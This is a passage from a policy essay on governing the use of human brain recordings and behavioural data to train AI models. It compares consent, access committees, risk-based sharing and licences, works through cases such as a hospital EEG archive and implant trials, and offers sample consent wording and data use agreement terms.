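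Others would require specific consent before anyone trains AI on the data. This respects participants' choices most directly, but it relies heavily on a signed form to protect them. At a January meeting on brain foundation models, summarized in the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting* (2026), the law professor Barbara Evans described the limits of consent as a privacy safeguard. She outlined a shift towards duties for whoever holds the data, including enforced standards for de-identification, access and use.

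Supporters of access committees want a group of people to apply such standards to each request. The working group also discussed a "data fiduciary", which is normally an organization with a legal duty to act in participants' interests. A fiduciary could object, on behalf of thousands of participants, to a use they would never hear about. Participants would still depend on its judgement, as UK Biobank's participants depend on the biobank's.

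Giving participants property rights would let them refuse or charge for each use, though most would probably sign those rights away. A milder version would let each person attach a licence to their recording, such as "medical research only". These licences would have to rely on contracts or a new law. Authors and photo agencies have sued AI companies over copyright, but Hanley and colleagues point out that copyright does not cover brain recordings because they are not expressive works.

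José M. Muñoz, who contributed to a brief supporting Guido Girardi in his case against Emotiv, suggests instead that laws regulate how neurodata is used, in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026). A ban on monitoring employees' brain activity could then apply whether the developer had trained its model on hospital EEGs or on customers' headset data. That would close many gaps, but lawmakers would have to agree on which uses to ban, and participants would have no say over the rest.

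### Sharing according to risk

The journal *Brain* published a proposal for risk-based sharing in 2026, by Hendriks, Beckel-Mitchener and colleagues, in *Risk-calibrated sharing of human brain data*. They argue that the burden of brain disorders creates a strong ethical reason to share data, but that some datasets are much riskier than others. They propose lower-, medium- and higher-risk categories based on two considerations:

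- how likely it is that someone could re-identify a person in the data, or link the data to a group that could be harmed
- how sensitive the conclusions are that someone could realistically draw from the data with current science, for example about health or behaviour

They suggest safeguards for these levels, including limits on access, different approaches to consent, and rules on how recipients use the data. By these criteria, a map of average brain activity across 30 volunteers would probably be lower risk than a recording from inside the skull of someone with a rare disease.

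This is more precise than NIH's draft policy, which would treat all images of the head alike. The researchers behind the Adolescent Brain and Cognitive Development Study, a large US project, also asked NIH for risk tiers, based on whether data are identified, identifiable or properly de-identified. Hendriks and colleagues also consider what the data reveal, so a scan with the face removed could still need protection if it predicted a serious illness.

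Archives can also lower the risk by sharing less detail. *The spectrum of data sharing policies in neuroimaging data repositories* describes archives that share only the coordinates of the brain regions with the strongest results. That protects participants well, but a developer could not pretrain a brain foundation model on coordinates alone. Hendriks and colleagues accept that such measures can reduce the data's scientific value.

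A dataset's risk category does not show what participants agreed to. A file of anonymous choices may be very low risk even if participants were promised that only academics would use it. It would make more sense for archives to decide how securely to store data based on risk, and which uses to allow based on the consent form.

The International Brain Initiative's *Operationalizing Responsible AI Processing of Brain Data* (2026) describes a July workshop in Bavaria where participants began drafting more practical guidance, in the form of a toolkit for researchers, companies and ethics committees. The organizers planned to send a first draft to the initiative's neuroethics group in September.

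### Safeguards that developers could adopt now

Hanley and colleagues propose minimum safeguards for the meantime, without trying to settle which position is right. For new data, they want consent forms to mention general-purpose pretraining, reuse in other fields, and later applications that may be commercial and non-medical. For old data, they say developers should read the original consent terms and flag datasets whose terms were written without this kind of training in mind. Developers should then avoid those datasets unless they get further authorization or have a "robust justification".

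That exception could become very broad, because a developer can nearly always describe its model as good for medicine. An ethics committee or the archive, rather than the developer, should therefore judge the justification.

Hanley and colleagues want developers who combine datasets to follow the strictest terms as an interim default, particularly if participants explicitly limited how their data could be used. Suppose a developer pools 77 EEG datasets and one forbids commercial use, as in the collection that Shahi and colleagues assembled. The developer would have to keep the whole model non-commercial or leave that dataset out. Most companies would leave it out, which would protect its participants, and the developer would lose little.

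The rule would exclude much more data if developers applied it to consent forms as well as licences. Many older forms may mention only research on one disease, and a developer who took them all literally might have too little data left. But the developer would also learn how much of the training data came from people who had agreed to a narrower use.

Hanley and colleagues also want developers to justify how they release a model so that others can review their reasoning. If the risks are unclear, they think developers should withhold the weights and let people use the model through a controlled service, even if this prevents some beneficial uses.

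### What would stricter rules cost?

Asking everyone for consent again would lose a lot of data. UK Biobank could contact about 85% of its original participants after the 2026 leak. If only half of those agreed to a new use, as in the review of health-records research that Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite, about 43% would remain. The losses would also bias the data, because many of the missing people would have died. In an old study of Alzheimer's disease, the remaining participants would tend to be those who had been younger or less ill, and a model trained on their data might work worse for the patients who need it most.

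Optional sharing can also make research harder to check. Addis and colleagues explain that if some participants refuse to share their data, other scientists can't reproduce the published results from the shared data alone. Some researchers may leave those participants out of the analysis, which wastes the participants' time and the funder's money. Canada's research ethics panel has clarified that journals may check results during peer review without participants' broad consent, but outside scientists often check results later.

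Controlled access can favour well-funded applicants. Hanley and colleagues warn that slow applications and vague terms such as "qualified researchers" help institutions with their own lawyers and administrators. Companies that sell headsets would also have an advantage, because they could keep training AI on their customers' recordings while university laboratories waited for permission to use public ones.

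Researchers can avoid some of these problems by running analyses where the data are stored instead of transferring the data. *Linking public and private neuroimaging data with decentralized analysis via NeuroFLAME Vaults* (Baker, Panta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each institution keeps its own scans ready for approved analyses. The researchers reproduced known findings on brain development, psychiatric disorders and substance use without transferring the sensitive data. However, they used ridge regression, a fairly simple statistical method. Pretraining a large model across many institutions would take far more computing and coordination.

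### Comparing the practices

| Practice | Respects what was said | Works for unforeseen uses | Binds companies | Survives release of the model | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access without names | Only if the form allowed any use | Yes, by allowing all of them | Barely | No | Very low |
| Sharing according to risk | Only if someone also checks the form | Partly, if someone updates the ratings | Yes, when access requires an agreement | Only if the agreement covers models | Depends on the risk |
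| Specific consent for AI training | Yes | No, researchers must ask again | Only through an agreement | Partly, since people can refuse release in advance | High for old data, low for new |
| Access committee | Yes, if it applies the form | Yes | Yes, once they sign | Only if the agreement covers models | Moderate |
| Property or licence rights | Depends on what people signed away | No, owners must agree again | Property would, but a contract binds only its signatories | Doubtful | Very high |
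| Strictest terms as a default | Yes, if developers read the forms | Partly | Only if an archive or law requires it | Only if the model's licence repeats the terms | Moderate to high |

None of these practices fully controls a model after its weights become public. Specific consent works best when researchers can still contact participants. When they can't, a committee works best, and it can also apply the choices participants made earlier, so an archive can use both.

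### A decades-old hospital EEG collection

The Neural Engineering Data Consortium (2025), which distributes Temple University Hospital's recordings, says the main collection contains 26,846 of them, made from 2002 to 2017. Its terms, adopted in June 2025, make the data free and "without restriction" apart from a few conditions. Users must credit the source and must not redistribute the data, try to re-identify anyone or use the data maliciously. The ban on redistribution refers to data, so a company that publishes the weights of a model trained on the data can argue that it has complied.

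Contacting all these patients is unrealistic, and many have probably died. A committee that includes patients should therefore decide on new uses. It could readily approve medical research and tools such as seizure detectors, because these are close to the recordings' original purpose. It should approve general-purpose models only if their developers keep the weights under controlled access. The hospital should publish how people are using the collection, and remove a patient's recordings on request if it can still find them. NEDC has a mailing list of registered users, so it could tell them which files to delete.

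Critics could say that new restrictions would come much too late, because companies already have the recordings and ZUNA is free to download. Shahi and colleagues' retrained version of REVE also suggests that developers can do without Temple's data. The restrictions might therefore burden honest academics without stopping anyone else.

But if developers can pretrain a useful model without Temple's patients, leaving those patients out of openly released general-purpose models does little harm to science. These patients also have one of the best claims to protection, since they may never have agreed to any research. A committee could not undo earlier training, but it could stop developers from using the collection in the same way again.

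### Choices from online experiments

Most of the choice data in Psych-101 should stay open. Anonymous choices are hard to connect to a person, and nobody could contact many of the participants to ask for consent. Restricting the dataset would make it harder for psychologists to check each other's work, and anyone who wanted to misuse it could find an existing copy.

The compilers should still read the consent form and licence for each of the 160 experiments. This would be tedious, but it would take less work than converting the experiments to text, which they have already done. They should remove any experiment whose participants were promised a narrower use, and publish a corrected version. If they can't find a form, they could keep the data only if the task was harmless and revealed nothing sensitive. In Psych-201, participants' diagnoses and questionnaire scores should be under controlled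 access, along with any personal information detailed enough to identify them.

This leaves participants with no way to object if a company uses their choices to build a more persuasive advertising system. A committee would not help much, because both the data and Centaur's weights are already public. Muñoz's approach works better here, because a law against manipulative uses would also cover models trained on social media posts or customer records.

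### Recordings from a company's implant trial

An implant company can ask its participants directly, so it has no good excuse for relying on a vague old consent form. In *Ethical implications of neurotechnology in industry-academia partnerships*, participants generally supported sharing neural data, but 7 of the 16 interviewed had concerns about how others would share or use the data. Some worried especially about data on their emotions or thoughts. One feared that partners might interpret results in ways that helped a product reach the market. The sample is small. Removing participants' names from the data would not resolve these concerns.

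The company should ask participants for consent to different uses separately. It has to use a person's recordings to adjust that person's own implant, so consent to this can be part of joining the trial. Training a model to improve the same medical device for other patients should be a separate choice. For a general-purpose or consumer product, the company should ask again once it can describe the product, and treat silence as a refusal. Someone outside the company should explain these choices, because participants may be afraid to upset the people who maintain their implants.

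If outside researchers need the recordings, the company could follow *The Human Intracerebral EEG Platform*, which describes a secure system for sharing recordings from electrodes inside the brain. Researchers need a data-sharing agreement and approval from ethics committees and the institutions responsible for the data. The consent form should also explain what will happen to the recordings if another company buys the business, since Hanley and colleagues expect some companies to sell or license brain data.

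But participants can't consent for other people. *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* warns that some devices may record sights or sounds in public places, including sensitive information about bystanders. The company should keep this material out of AI training unless it can remove the bystanders from it. The NIH BRAIN Initiative says that a group working on implanted brain-computer interfaces is writing a checklist for informed consent, which could cover all of these points.

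So few people have implants that each refusal could slow the development of devices that help paralysed people speak or move. Such a delay would seriously harm future patients. But this concern applies mainly to medical devices, and the company can explain to each participant why their recordings matter. If many still refused, the company would have reason to change the terms, but not to stop asking for consent.

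### A new study that trains a human-like AI system

When researchers record people in order to train AI, training is the primary use of the data, not a secondary one, so they must explain it in the main consent form. They should also offer a separate choice about commercial general-purpose training, and a refusal should cover models trained on the recordings as well as the recordings themselves. Otherwise the researchers could release a model trained on everyone's recordings, and companies could use it even though some participants had refused.

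The main clause could read:

> We will record your brain activity and choices to train an AI system that predicts and imitates how people respond. We will remove your name, but someone with another recording of you might still recognize yours. Only researchers approved by our access committee may use your recordings or any model trained on them, unless you say yes to the separate question below. You can withdraw at any time. We will then delete your recordings and, within 12 months, stop using any unreleased model trained on them.

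The separate question could read:

> May we also use your recordings to train general-purpose AI models that companies can use and sell? Future products could include advertising, workplace monitoring or AI that imitates people, but nobody can list them all. You will not receive a share of any profits. We plan to release these models publicly on [date]. After that, we cannot remove the influence of your recordings from them.
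>
> Yes / No
>
> Your answer will not affect your place in the study or your payment. If you leave this blank, we will take it as a no.

The wording is meant to prevent particular misunderstandings:

- "Predicts and imitates" tells people what the system is for, which "improve AI" would not. A study that will imitate individual participants should say so explicitly.
- "Might still recognize yours" avoids promising anonymity that researchers can't guarantee.
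- "Or any model trained on them" stops someone from avoiding the committee by sharing the weights instead of the recordings.
- "At any time" is realistic only because the researchers keep these weights under control. The 12 months let them handle several withdrawals in one round of retraining.
- "Companies can use and sell" is clearer than "commercial partners", which could mean only the companies that helped with the study.
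- "Advertising, workplace monitoring or AI that imitates people" gives examples that might put someone off. A list of medical benefits would make the choice look easier than it is.
- "A share of any profits" tells people where they stand. If a company has agreed to fund a patient group or give hospitals cheap access, the researchers should describe that here.
- "On [date]" gives participants a deadline for changing their minds.
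- "Will not affect your place in the study or your payment" makes it easier to refuse.
- "Take it as a no" prevents researchers from counting confusion as agreement.

Canada already requires something similar. Addis and colleagues explain that researchers there should normally ask for consent to unspecified future use separately from consent to join the study. They note that Open Brain Consent's template no longer fits this policy when it makes open sharing a condition of taking part. An ethics committee can allow an exception, for instance when a study aims to create a large shared dataset.

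A research team could reasonably ask for that exception. If it scans three people for dozens of hours each and one says no, the publicly released model loses about a third of its data, and outside scientists couldn't reproduce the full model's results from the public recordings. But the team could let them test the full model on a secure platform, and recruit more people if it wanted a larger public model. The exception is easier to justify for sharing with other researchers than for commercial training, which the study doesn't need in order to answer its scientific question.

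### Carrying the terms over to the model

A consent form binds the researchers who wrote it, so they need a data use agreement to pass its limits on to everyone else. For AI training, the agreement should contain at least these terms:

| Term | What it requires | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Weights, fine-tuned versions and internal summaries of a person's data count as data | The archive |
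| Purpose | Every user of the model keeps to the uses that participants allowed | The access committee, before approving each new use |
| Release | No public weights unless participants agreed and an independent expert has tested for leaks | The access committee |
| Identification | Nobody tries to recognize participants or extract their data | The archive and privacy regulators |
| Records | The developer lists the datasets used for each version | Auditors chosen by the archive |
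| Withdrawal | The developer leaves the person out of the next version and retires the old one by a set date | The archive |
| Transfer | Partners, customers and buyers of the company accept the same terms before they get the model | The archive, in court if necessary |
| End of project | The developer deletes the weights or gives them to the archive | The archive and the research funder |
| Breach | The developer stops distributing the model and pays a fixed sum | The archive, or participants if the agreement lets them sue |

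If participants have agreed to public release, the terms on withdrawal, transfer and deletion can apply only to versions that the developer still controls. The agreement should say this plainly, so nobody relies on a promise the developer can't keep.

Some institutions already set terms for models, as NIH does for generative models trained on its controlled-access genetic data. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* lets researchers keep a model's design but requires them to return the weights learned from participants' data, so that other approved researchers can use them. Researchers may also give the trained model to outsiders, unless it could reproduce participants' records or generate equivalent ones. A seizure detector might pass this test, but a model that generates EEG, such as ZUNA, would probably fail.

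UK Biobank leaves researchers to judge whether their own model is safe to share, although they may have strong reasons to release it. If they judge it safe, they can largely choose the terms on which others use it. UK Biobank's rules do much more to prevent leaks than to limit the model's use to the purposes participants accepted.

UK LLC, which provides secure access to linked data from British long-term health studies, is stricter. It does not allow any AI model to leave its secure environment. This makes it much easier to control what models are used for, but it also prevents a hospital from using a helpful model on its own patients. The terms in the table would allow that hospital to use the model if it accepted the same limits.

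These rules work only if someone checks that developers follow them. UK Biobank's contract already allowed audits, and it had tools for finding exposed data, but it did not learn of the 2026 leak through either. Archives should therefore charge commercial developers enough to pay for regular audits, with lower fees for small academic teams. Banning a developer from future data may be a weak punishment once it has the model it wanted, so the fixed payment for breaking the agreement has to be large enough to make a breach unprofitable.
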